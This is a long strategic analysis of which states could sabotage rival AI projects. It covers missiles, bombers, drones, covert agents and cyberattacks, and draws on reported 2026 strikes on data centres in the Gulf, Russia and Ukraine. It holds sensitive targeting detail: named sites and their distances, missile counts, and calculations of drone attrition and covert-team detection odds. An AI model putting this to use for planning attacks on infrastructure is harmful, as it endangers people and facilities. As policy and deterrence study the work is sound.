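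A stable deterrent that relied on China's present lack of conventional range might not last ten years. In September 2024 China fired an unarmed intercontinental missile about 11,000 km into the Pacific, further than the distance from Jiamusi to Memphis. The missile, a DF-31B, belongs to China's nuclear force, and a nuclear warhead can miss by a hundred metres and still destroy a building. A conventional version would need better accuracy, which China has already achieved at shorter ranges. The Defense Intelligence Agency expects China to have about 4,000 hypersonic missiles and 5,000 land-attack cruise missiles by 2035.

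Attackers on the ground avoid the problem of distance. Delaney places unattributed sabotage of data centres and their power connections below missile strikes on his ladder of escalation, and Ukraine's attack on the Russian bomber bases shows that a state can launch drones from inside its enemy's territory. Such an operation depends on people and equipment staying hidden until the day of the attack. One successful attack would be easier to arrange than simultaneous attacks on 25 sites, but it would alert guards at every other site.

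### American strikes on Chinese data centres

In June 2025 seven B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri to Iran, bombed its nuclear sites and flew home. The raid showed that American bombers can attack the other side of the world without using a foreign runway, though China is a much harder target.

Horinger is about 10,800 km from the B-2s' base in Missouri. The B-2 can fly about 11,000 km without refuelling, so it would need tankers to get home, and probably on the way out as well to leave a margin. Tankers are large, slow and easy to see on radar, so they would have to stay well away from Chinese fighters. They would also have to take off from airfields in places such as Alaska, Japan or Guam.

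Some of those airfields are vulnerable. China's DF-26 missile has a range of 3,000 to 4,000 km, which is enough, or very nearly enough, to reach Guam, roughly 2,900 km from the Chinese coast. Kadena, the main American air base on Okinawa, is within range of a much greater variety of Chinese missiles. The defences of these bases are also weaker than they were. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 depleted American stocks of ballistic missile interceptors, according to ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026).

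The outcome therefore depends on who strikes first. If the United States attacked without warning, its tankers and bases would still be intact. If it attacked during a war over Taiwan, China might already have damaged the runways, leaving bombers from the continental United States to carry out most of the strikes. Aircraft already in the air would be safer than those on the ground, because Jones and colleagues expect China to have difficulty hitting moving targets.

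Missiles let the attacker strike from a distance, but not everywhere in China. Horinger is about 1,500 km from the open waters of the East China Sea, just within range of a Tomahawk cruise missile fired from a submarine. Zhongwei, a data centre hub in inland Ningxia, is about 1,900 km from the same waters and out of range. A submarine could get several hundred kilometres closer by entering the shallow Yellow Sea. China's weakness in hunting submarines, which Jones and colleagues also describe, makes that more feasible than it would be against a better-prepared opponent. But a submarine carries a limited number of missiles and cannot reload at sea during a battle.

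China's government has encouraged companies to build data centres in its western and northern provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. This also puts the data centres beyond the reach of many American weapons. The standard long-range missile on American bombers flies about 900 km, so a bomber would have to cross hundreds of kilometres of Chinese territory to use it against data centres in Ningxia, in the north-west.

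A B-2 on its way to a data centre in China would face long-range surface-to-air missiles, modern fighters and a dense network of radars. According to the Department of War, China also has over-the-horizon radars that can probably detect aircraft and ships far out in the Pacific, between the first island chain, which runs through Japan, and the second, which runs through Guam. Detecting a stealth aircraft is much harder, and so is guiding a missile to it with these radars, because they give only a rough position. The American raid on Iran is weak evidence of how the B-2 would fare against China, because Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defences beforehand. The United States has fewer than twenty B-2s, so losing even two or three per mission would soon end a campaign. Its successor, the B-21, should make this kind of attack easier once the Air Force has many of them.

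The reported shortage of American long-range missiles has little bearing on an attack on Chinese data centres, because the missiles in question could not reach them from any base the United States is likely to use. CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles* (2026) reports the shortage. Israel National News' *US faces missile shortfall after Iran war drained stockpiles* (2026), citing Reuters, identifies the missiles as ATACMS and PrSM, which the army fires from the ground over distances of a few hundred kilometres.

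The wider shortage of precision-guided munitions matters more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) describes stocks as severely depleted and expects replenishment to take years. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (2026) describes a "window of vulnerability" until stocks recover. But Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) finds that by November some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short.

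By a rough calculation, the United States would need 600 missiles to hit each of three buildings twice at 50 sites like Horinger, if half of the missiles got through. A B-52 can carry about 20, so 30 aircraft could launch them in one mission if each came close enough. Six hundred missiles would be a large share of those available after the Iran war, and they would also be needed to defend Taiwan. Guided bombs are far more plentiful, but an aircraft has to fly almost over the target to drop them.

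The United States therefore has an advantage in reach, and a few large Chinese sites near the coast would be in serious danger from the first day of a conflict. But destroying nine-tenths of Chinese AI compute, much of it inland and at locations that outsiders have not counted, would take a sustained air campaign against a nuclear power.

### Chip factories are easier to reach

Taiwan is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland at its narrowest point. China could hit the island's chip factories with its shortest-range ballistic missiles, which fly 300 to 1,000 km, as well as with aircraft and cruise missiles. It could attack from its own territory, using many launchers at once. South Korea's factories, which make most of the high-bandwidth memory in American AI chips, are also well within range.

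China could therefore damage the American AI industry by attacking chip factories in Taiwan, even though it cannot reach Texas. An early attack on the factories would delay the industry longer than an attack on data centres. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is building factories in Arizona, about 9,100 km from Jiamusi. China will lose some of this leverage as more production moves there.

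A Chinese threat to bomb chip factories in Taiwan differs from a threat to bomb an American data centre because the victims would be Taiwanese and the attack could start a war that China's leaders would presumably want to fight on their own timetable. A strike on South Korea would be an attack on an American treaty ally. China's own developers would also lose chips. The threat is most believable if war over Taiwan has already begun, but by then a warning about AI would no longer be either government's main concern.

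The United States has a similar opportunity. China makes many of its most advanced chips in and around Shanghai and Shenzhen, which are both on the coast and within range of missiles from ships, submarines and bombers. An American attack on these factories would avoid the long flight inland. Chinese companies would also find the lost chips harder to replace because they have fewer alternative suppliers.

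### When a conventional missile looks nuclear

A state can detect a ballistic missile soon after launch, but it cannot tell what kind of warhead the missile carries. The Department of War reports that China's infrared satellites can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and get a warning to a command centre in three or four minutes. American satellites also detect missile launches. A missile from north-east China would take about half an hour to reach Seattle, and American leaders would have to allow for the possibility of a nuclear attack throughout the flight.

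Strategists call this problem warhead ambiguity. It is most dangerous when the missile might be heading for nuclear forces, because a government that waits for the explosion may lose some of the weapons it would use to retaliate.

Shortly before the Pentagon confirmed the DF-27, Delaney noted that China seemingly could not use its long-range DF-41 and DF-5B missiles for a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. He thought this might make China especially reluctant to attack American data centres with missiles.

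To strike Abilene, Memphis and the other large sites beyond the DF-27's range, China would still have to use a missile from its nuclear force, and Delaney's objection applies in full. For targets around Seattle, China now has a missile with an acknowledged conventional role, so American leaders would have some reason to think that the warhead might be conventional, but they could not be sure. Erickson cites the Pentagon's 2024 report, which listed a possible nuclear payload for the DF-27 alongside its conventional ones, and he warns that mixing the two in one family of missiles raises the risk of misinterpretation in a crisis.

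The US Navy's base for its Pacific ballistic missile submarines, which carry a large part of the American nuclear arsenal, is about 30 km from Seattle. Early in the flight, nobody could tell whether a missile was aimed at a data centre near the city or at the submarines, and a warhead that can manoeuvre would keep its destination uncertain for longer. The missile would also cross the Russian Far East, so Russia's warning system would detect it too.

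A salvo of two or three Chinese missiles would look more like a warning than an attempt to disarm the United States, because a country starting a nuclear war would hardly begin with so few. But two or three conventional warheads would do little damage to an AI industry with dozens of large sites. A larger salvo could do more damage, but it would also look more like a nuclear first strike. Russia would face the same problem if it threatened to fire hundreds of cruise missiles, because its standard air-launched missile, the Kh-101, has a nuclear version that looks almost identical.

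China could tell the United States in advance that the warheads were conventional. It gave notice of its September 2024 test launch, so a channel for such messages exists. But prior notice would give the target time to prepare, and American leaders might suspect a trick. Russia's long use of Kh-101s against Ukraine shows that firing nuclear-capable missiles does not automatically set off a nuclear crisis, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to launch in reply.

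American strikes on China would carry a different version of the risk, because China could mistake bombers overhead for the start of an attack on its missile silos. The B-2 and the B-52 can both carry nuclear weapons. Neither they nor the cruise missiles they fire produce the long, hot plume that warning satellites look for, so China might learn of the attack only when the first buildings exploded. It would then know that those warheads were conventional, but not what was coming next. One of its three new silo fields is in Inner Mongolia, the same region as Horinger, and the Department of War thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 silos across the three.

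China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Department of War believes that Beijing wants its nuclear forces to deter non-nuclear attacks too. The department also believes that China is making progress towards launching its missiles on warning, before an enemy's warheads land. An American president could not rule out a nuclear reply to a raid on Chinese data centres, even if the bombers were sure of reaching their targets.

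## How far can middle powers and smaller states strike?

No middle power can hit the largest American data centres with conventional weapons fired from its own territory. Several can reach data centres elsewhere in their region, and Iran and Ukraine both attacked some in 2026. South Korea could in theory reach two of China's large AI sites. Iran can reach data centres that American companies have built in the Gulf.

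### Who can reach what

Governments seldom publish the true ranges of their weapons, so the table uses commonly published estimates.

| State | Main long-range conventional weapons | AI targets within range |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Aircraft with tankers: about 2,300 km | Data centres in the Gulf |
| Iran | Ballistic missiles and drones: 2,000 km or more | Data centres in the Gulf |
| Ukraine | Drones: about 2,000 km | Data centres in European Russia |
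| South Korea | Cruise missiles: up to about 1,500 km | Zhangbei, Horinger and chip factories in Shanghai |
| Japan | Tomahawk cruise missiles: 1,600 km; its own Type 12: about 1,000 km | Chip factories in Shanghai |
| India | Cruise missiles: 450 km or more, with a 1,000 km type in testing | Data centres around Chengdu, with aircraft or the newer missile |
| United Kingdom | Tomahawks from submarines: 1,600 km | Most American sites and much of eastern China, in principle |
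| France | Cruise missiles from submarines and frigates: about 1,000 km | The same countries, but less far inland |

Israel and India also have ballistic missiles with much longer ranges. Analysts associate these with nuclear weapons, which the definition of reach leaves out.

Seoul is about 1,130 km from Alibaba's site at Zhangbei and 1,350 km from Huawei's at Horinger. Seoul is closer to Horinger than an American submarine could get in the open waters of the East China Sea. But South Korea built its missiles to fight North Korea, and they would have to cross some of the best-defended airspace in China. Kumamoto, in south-west Japan, is about 1,700 km from Zhangbei and 1,900 km from Horinger, so a Japanese ship would have to sail closer to use its Tomahawks. Shanghai's chip factories are only about 900 km from Kumamoto.

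Britain and France can strike across oceans because they have nuclear-powered submarines armed with conventional cruise missiles. A British submarine off the Atlantic or Gulf coast could in principle reach Memphis, Abilene, Richland Parish and New Carlisle. This matters little in practice because the United States is Britain's closest ally and sells it the missiles. Against China, either navy could probably send one or two submarines carrying a few dozen missiles in total. Attacking 50 sites like Horinger would take about 600 missiles, by the rough calculation made earlier for an American attack.

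Most other states can hit only their neighbours. Their aircraft can fly a few hundred kilometres and return, and their rockets often have a range of about 300 km. This range is common because the main exporters agreed in 1987, in the Missile Technology Control Regime, to restrict exports of missiles that could carry a 500 kg payload further. Some of these states still have valuable targets within range. Estonia has American launchers that can fire 300 km missiles, and St Petersburg is about 130 km from the Estonian border.

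North Korea perhaps benefits most from its location. SK Hynix, one of South Korea's main producers of high-bandwidth memory, has its headquarters and a large factory at Icheon, less than 100 km from the border. North Korea could therefore damage the supply of American AI chips with short-range missiles, although it would be attacking an American treaty ally.

Cheap drones are narrowing the gap in striking range between regional powers and everyone else. Governments that could never have built or bought a missile with a 2,000 km range can now get a drone that flies that far. In July 2024 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, hit Tel Aviv with a drone from about 2,000 km away. Such a drone carries much less explosive than a ballistic missile and flies slowly enough for fighter jets to intercept it.

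### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore the resources and data held only at two of the facilities. Most customers had already restarted elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still copy.

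Iranian drones struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in April, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026). On 21 July Iran fired missiles at one of them, saying that Amazon provides cloud services to American military intelligence. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region by early August, including one in Iran that American forces hit.

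Cloud companies protect customers by keeping copies in several "availability zones", each a cluster of one or more data centres. Amazon admitted that the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. Engineers usually plan for accidents, which tend to strike one site at a time. If each of six sites had an independent 1% chance of being out of action at any given moment, three or more would be out together only about one time in 50,000, but an attacker can choose to hit three.

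Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity. CNN is therefore not quite right to call physical attacks on data centres unique to 2026. They did become more frequent that year, and a conservative count had reached 27 by 17 October.

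### Data centres built abroad

Iran has no conventional weapon that can reach Tennessee or Texas, but Abu Dhabi is only about 230 km from the Iranian coast. OpenAI's planned Stargate UAE site there could hold nearly twice as much compute by 2028 as Colossus 2 held in July 2026. By building in the Gulf, American companies are putting a large AI target within range of a regional power that could not reach it in the United States.

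In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared sites linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to be legitimate targets.

By September the Emirati government was revising its AI data center plans, according to six people familiar with them cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It had planned a single campus of about ten square miles, with 5 gigawatts of capacity. A Chinese summary of the plans, 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), reports that officials now expect to spread most of it over several locations. They are also considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, and interceptors and jammers against drones and missiles. Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as military data, might go inside mountains.

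The first phase is going ahead with modifications. It will cost $30 billion and includes a 1-gigawatt cluster, whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says construction is on schedule. So Iran's attacks and threats have changed the project without stopping it. This fits both Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a threat makes a determined builder spend heavily on protection and Wildeford and Delaney's objection that a builder can disperse and go underground.

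Dispersal would keep an attack that overwhelms the defences of one site from destroying the whole project. If the UAE spread 5 gigawatts evenly over ten sites, each successful attack would remove a tenth of the capacity. Every site would still be within Iran's range, since nowhere in the UAE is more than about 450 km from the Iranian coast. The government would also have ten places to defend, and it would give up some of the benefit of a large single site for training the most capable models.

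Cost also favours the attacker. Analysts commonly estimate that an Iranian Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000. At $35,000 each, a thousand would cost $35 million, roughly a thousandth of the cost of the first phase. Even if defenders shot down 95% of them, 50 would get through.

In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the subsea cables connecting them would be targets if the fighting resumed, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. He was threatening punishment to deter a new war, not demanding that anyone stop developing AI. Investors still have to take the threat seriously. An insurance broker told CNN that some clients were hesitating to go ahead and that some insurers were not comfortable with the risk.

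Building abroad can also protect a country's data. Ukraine stores critical data in allied European countries. Russian missiles could easily reach those servers, but Russia would have to attack a NATO member to hit them. After Ukraine's strikes, Russian companies began to look for backup capacity in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*. Belarus borders Ukraine and is well within range, so the protection there would be mostly political. Ukraine would have to decide whether a Russian company's servers were worth attacking another country.

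### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a series of drone strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September 2026, and Ukraine responded with strikes on Russian data centres in October. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes the September strikes on Kyiv, and an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), gives the dates of the Ukrainian strikes.

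The evidence for the later Russian strikes consists largely of claims by Russia's Defence Ministry, reported in AiF's *ВС РФ поразили серверные помещения ЦОД и объекты НПЗ на Украине* (2026), CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) and the Chinese news agency 新华社's *俄国防部称打击乌数据中心、无人机工厂及船只* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage, but services ran from backup sites |
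| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown; several television channels went off the air |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Wide disruption to Yandex's services |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules fully out of action |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Third Yandex site hit in four days |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damage to a site still under construction |
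| 18 October | Ukraine | VK, near St Petersburg | Normal service, according to the company |
| Reported 22 November | Russia | MKM Telecom, Ukraine | Hits on server rooms |
| Reported 2 December | Russia | Data centre in Dnipro | Unclear |
| 3 December | Russia | Data centre in Kyiv region | Unclear |

The Russian sites were about 300 to 850 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres. It lost three within four days, and people across Russia had trouble with banking, taxis and online shopping. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia does not have enough air defence to cover such a large country.

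The sites that Ukraine hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). *С какими последствиями атак на ЦОДы столкнулись операторы центров* (2026), from the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ, puts Yandex's loss at about 115 megawatts. Operators were 150 to 200 megawatts short even before the attacks. Most services were back within weeks, but full repairs could take up to six months. Most experts who spoke to the Associated Press expected repairs to take months, if not years.

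By comparison, a country whose compute grew 2.6-fold a year would replace an 11% loss in about six weeks. This comparison is rough because data centre capacity and AI compute are different measures. Russia, however, cannot easily buy replacement chips. The Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia's A100, an American chip from 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the loss to set back Russian AI but to have little effect on the global race, because Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China.

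Despite the scale of the damage, Yandex says it restored access to 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud (Meduza, *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). The rest was on badly damaged equipment and had no backup on the platform.

After Ukraine's reply, Russia continued its attacks into December. It hit five Ukrainian data centres in October, according to *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a tally of Defence Ministry reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Ukraine's later attacks are less clearly documented. The VK site appears to be the last Russian target named in press reports, although Ветохин (2026) writes in *Восстановление после атак* of massed attacks in both October and November.

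Deterrence evidently failed at the start. Russian commanders attacked Ukrainian data centres even though they knew Ukraine's drones could reach Russia's, since Ukraine had been hitting Russian refineries for years. They may have thought that Russia had less to lose. If so, they were wrong, because Russian law requires companies to keep data in Russia, while Ukraine had moved much of its critical data abroad.

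Retaliation can deter a state, but only to the extent that the state can avoid it by holding back. In the earlier formula, a state that held back suffered nothing. If the enemy instead attacks with probability *q* even when the state holds back, the punishment counts for only (*p* − *q*)·*C*. With *p* at 0.9, a punishment of 39 counts for about 35 if *q* is zero, but only about 4 if *q* is 0.8.

In a full-scale war *q* is high for almost any useful target. Russia had little reason to think that sparing data centres would protect its own, and neither government seems to have offered the other such a bargain. The exchange is good evidence that two states may attack each other even when each is within the other's reach, but weaker evidence about a peacetime threat with clear terms.

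### Attacks launched from inside the target country

A state doesn't need long-range weapons if it can get people or drones close to the target. The clearest example is Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases, which used small drones launched from inside Russia. One of the bases hit, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, about twice the range of Ukraine's long-range drones. Ukraine reported hits on 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20.

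Israel used a similar approach later that month, when its agents launched drones inside Iran to support an air attack. Israel already had the range to bomb Iran, but the agents helped by disabling air defences and missile launchers before the aircraft arrived.

These operations take a long time to prepare. President Zelensky said the Ukrainian raid took about a year and a half. A government that wanted to stop an AI project in its final months would need to start preparing well before it knew how close the project was to completion.

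Hiding the operation also gets harder as the number of targets grows. Suppose a team at each site has a 90% chance of staying undiscovered, independently of the others. Six sites hold about half of the American capacity on Epoch AI's list, and the chance that all six teams stay hidden is 53%. For the roughly 25 sites that hold 90% of the capacity, the chance falls to 7%. The true figure could be lower, because police who caught one team would start looking for the rest, or higher, because a well-run organisation might keep all of its teams hidden. Ukraine aimed at five bases in June 2025 and did most of its damage at two.

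Small drones are also better suited to attacking fuelled bombers on an open airfield, which burn easily, than a large building such as a data centre. But the Associated Press notes that even a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data centre.

Weapons that depend on secrecy are also harder to use as a deterrent. A government can test a missile in public to show rivals what it can do, but if it tells a rival that it has drones near the rival's data centres, the rival will search for them. It can still point to past operations, as Ukraine now can, and leave others to wonder what else it has prepared. MIRI's condition that a capability be credible is harder to meet with hidden weapons, particularly for a state that has never carried out such an attack.

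Agents can also act in countries that are not at war. On 18 October 2026 someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania, a NATO member, and CEOBS cites claims that Russia had commissioned the attack. The arsonists were probably targeting equipment for the Starlink satellite network rather than AI. But the attack suggests that a government may risk attacking a data centre on NATO territory if it can deny responsibility. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (OBrien, 2026), the historian Phillips O'Brien predicts more attacks on data centres in conflicts short of war.

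### From wartime cloud sites to a frontier project

Frontier data centres share the physical vulnerability of those in the Gulf, because they are also large, fixed in place and hard to conceal. American sites have little air defence, so a drone that got close would probably meet less opposition than Iranian drones met in the Gulf.

Large AI projects are much bigger targets. The 115 megawatts Yandex lost is little more than a tenth of the 1-gigawatt cluster planned in Abu Dhabi. Ukraine disabled about a ninth of Russia's capacity with five attacks over eleven days, and Russia could not easily import new chips. By the earlier calculation, even destroying 90% of installed American compute would delay a project by only about eight months, because undamaged chip factories would keep delivering new chips in growing numbers.

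Reports of lost data and failed services are also a poor measure of the effect on a frontier project. A cloud company's customers are harmed as soon as their service stops, but the developers of a frontier model can keep copies of it at several sites and resume training from the latest one, provided they still have enough chips. An attack that disrupts a bank for a week may delay their training by only a few days. The number of chips destroyed is a more relevant measure, but neither Amazon nor Yandex has published it.

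Distance protects the American interior from nearly every country in the table of ranges. Middle powers would need submarines or agents to reach it, and the two with suitable submarines are American allies. China is more exposed to its neighbours, because its eastern factories and some of its northern data centres are within range of South Korean or Japanese missiles, but it can retaliate with far more missiles than either country could fire.

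Iran, Russia and Ukraine were also already at war when they attacked. Each was being bombarded, so attacking one more kind of target added little to the danger it faced. A middle power that struck a frontier project in peacetime would be starting a war with a nuclear power, perhaps based on disputed intelligence about the project's progress. No government did this in the attacks of 2026.

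## Which states could disrupt a rival's AI project by hacking?

The United States and China could probably interrupt each other's AI projects by hacking, and Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom might be able to do the same. Hacking may appeal to states without long-range missiles because it can reach a data centre at any distance. But few states have ever carried out a destructive cyberattack, and in most publicly known cyberattacks the victim recovered within hours or weeks.

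### Why access cannot be counted like missiles

Hackers usually have to break into each network separately, whereas a missile that can hit one data centre can hit any other within its range. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* divides a hacking operation into four steps: finding a weakness, exploiting it unnoticed, gaining control of the system, and keeping control until the attack has had its effect. A victim that discovers the operation at any point can delete the malware or repair the flaw, which usually ends it. A successful attack also shows the victim what to fix, so the same access may work only once.

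The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2017 that nobody can store a cyber weapon and be confident it will work when needed. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one reason cyber weapons have mattered so little strategically.

If an attacker with access to a data centre has a 5% chance each month of losing that access to a software update, new equipment or an alert guard, the chance of still having it after a year is 54%. For the six sites that hold about half of the listed American capacity, the chance of still having access to all of them would be about 2.5% if access to each were lost independently. The attacker's real odds could be much better, because one company may run several sites from the same network. A single intrusion could then disrupt several sites, which would otherwise take several missiles.

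Hackers' access also goes out of date as the target grows. Russian hackers spent 31 months preparing their 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid. If the capacity of the world's largest AI site kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase about twentyfold in that time.

### Theft, interruption and lasting damage

Governments hack foreign companies mostly to steal information, which leaves the victim's project running. Theft can still matter for deterrence because a state can learn from it how far its rival has got, and because it can make winning less valuable. A leader whose rival will soon have a copy of the model cannot expect lasting dominance. In the earlier example, the project cost 20 units and had a 55% chance of surviving sabotage. If the risk of theft cut the value of success from 100 units to 30, the project would no longer be worth starting. However, the thief would need enough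 compute to run and improve the stolen model, which most small states lack.

A spy agency that is stealing useful information from an AI project has a reason not to sabotage it, since an attack would probably expose the agency's access.

Interrupting a project for a few days does little to stop it, since developers can resume training from a saved copy. If an attacker halted work for five days every month, a project with a year left would take about 2.4 months longer. To add a year, the attacker would have to keep the project idle half the time while the developer's security staff looked for the cause.

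Covert interference could delay a project longer, because the developer would lose all the work done since the interference began. MIRI doubts it would stay hidden for long, since developers track a model's performance closely during training. A government that threatened this kind of sabotage would also tell the developer what to look for.

A developer might halt its own project if it could not tell how far an intruder had got. In 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The cyber conflict scholar Max Smeets explains in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that they never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down anyway, partly to keep the malware from spreading.

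Denial therefore requires lasting damage to much of the hardware, or interruptions the attacker can repeat for months. Punishment requires less, because a state could threaten to cut off electricity or water in the rival's cities, and even a short outage would cause harm. But the harm would have to be very large to outweigh the value of superintelligence.

### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet was a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2009 and 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that it took five years to develop. The attackers tested the worm on a replica of the plant that they built with centrifuges from Libya's abandoned nuclear programme. A Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped them collect information about the Natanz plant.

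The worm made the failures look random, and Iran dismissed some of its scientists for incompetence. The worm also spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010.

MIRI estimates that the Stuxnet worm affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates ranged from 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attacks.

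The same proportion of damage would delay an AI project much less, by about six weeks at the recent world rate of growth in compute, or about three months at the 50% a year that China might manage. MIRI also expects that operators who saw their chips failing would cut the power before the damage spread. Operators run many kinds of hardware in separate organisations, which makes it harder for an attack to reach all of it, although the largest American sites rely heavily on a few Nvidia designs.

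Stuxnet is weak evidence of what the United States could do today, because it is more than fifteen years old. American planners later prepared Nitro Zeus, a much broader attack on Iran's infrastructure, in case nuclear talks failed. They never carried it out, so nobody outside government knows whether it would have worked.

### The attacks on Ukraine and the trade-off between speed, intensity and control

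Ukraine is the best place to look for evidence about a capable attacker with plenty of practice. Maschmeyer studied five Russian operations there between 2014 and 2017. Four of them show how much the results varied:

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | About 3 months | Computers failed days before the vote | Within about 20 hours, from backups |
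| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost electricity | 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost electricity | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Malware destroyed data in Ukraine and many other countries | Much of the data was lost for good |

The attackers were lucky in 2015, because all the affected electricity companies had found signs of the intrusion months earlier but none had acted. Staff restored the supply by switching to manual control. The 2016 malware could in theory have caused lasting physical damage, but that part of the attack failed because the hackers made a basic mistake in addressing the equipment.

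Maschmeyer explains these results by a trade-off among speed, intensity and control. An attacker wants all three, but improving one tends to worsen the others. Speed is how quickly an operation produces an effect after it starts. Intensity combines the severity of the damage with the number of targets. Control covers both the target system and the consequences of the attack. For example, an attacker who hurries makes mistakes, and one who spreads malware widely is more likely to be noticed or to hit the wrong victims.

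The NotPetya malware was fast and intense but badly controlled. It caused billions of dollars of damage around the world, including to Russian companies. A state that used similar malware against a rival's data centres might also damage its own, because AI developers in different countries use much of the same hardware and software.

In MAIM, the threat of sabotage matters most when a rival is close to superintelligence. At that point, the attacker needs to act quickly and do lasting damage. Maschmeyer (2022) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. A state could avoid part of this problem by preparing years ahead, but it would have to guess which companies and sites would matter.

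Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that the theory ignores several key factors, and Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI is lifting the old limits. Five operations by one country are also a small sample. Caracas briefly lost power in 2026 as American forces entered Venezuela, and Bahrami and colleagues count the outage as a well-timed cyberattack. They add that it was a single operation against a much weaker opponent, in support of soldiers on the ground.

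### How the main states compare

RAND's 2024 work on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, sorts hacking operations into five levels of operational capacity (OC). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, still use the same definitions:

| Level | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
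| OC1 | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Amateur |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| OC3 | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate or insider |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top state, on a top priority |

An OC4 operation requires $10 million, which almost any government could find, but also a hundred experienced people and extensive existing infrastructure. OC5 attackers have access built up over decades and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations, though they can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

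Two older rankings cover many of the same countries. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, placed 15 states in three tiers in *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*. Tier One states had world-leading strengths in every category, Tier Two states had them in some, and Tier Three states had significant weaknesses. Harvard's Belfer Center ranked 30 states in its *National Cyber Power Index 2022*. Both rankings are out of date, since they predate the 2023 disclosure of China's access to American infrastructure.

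RAND does not assign countries to its levels, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement from the public record:

| State | IISS, 2021 | Belfer, 2022 | Best-known disruptive operation or access | Probable highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tier One | 1st | Stuxnet | OC5 |
| China | Tier Two | 2nd | Volt Typhoon (access only) | OC5 |
| Russia | Tier Two | 3rd | Ukraine's grid; NotPetya | OC5 |
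| United Kingdom | Tier Two | 4th | Attacks on Islamic State's propaganda | OC4 or OC5 |
| Israel | Tier Two | Outside top ten | Stuxnet | OC4 or OC5 |
| Iran | Tier Three | 10th | Saudi Aramco, 2012 | OC4 |
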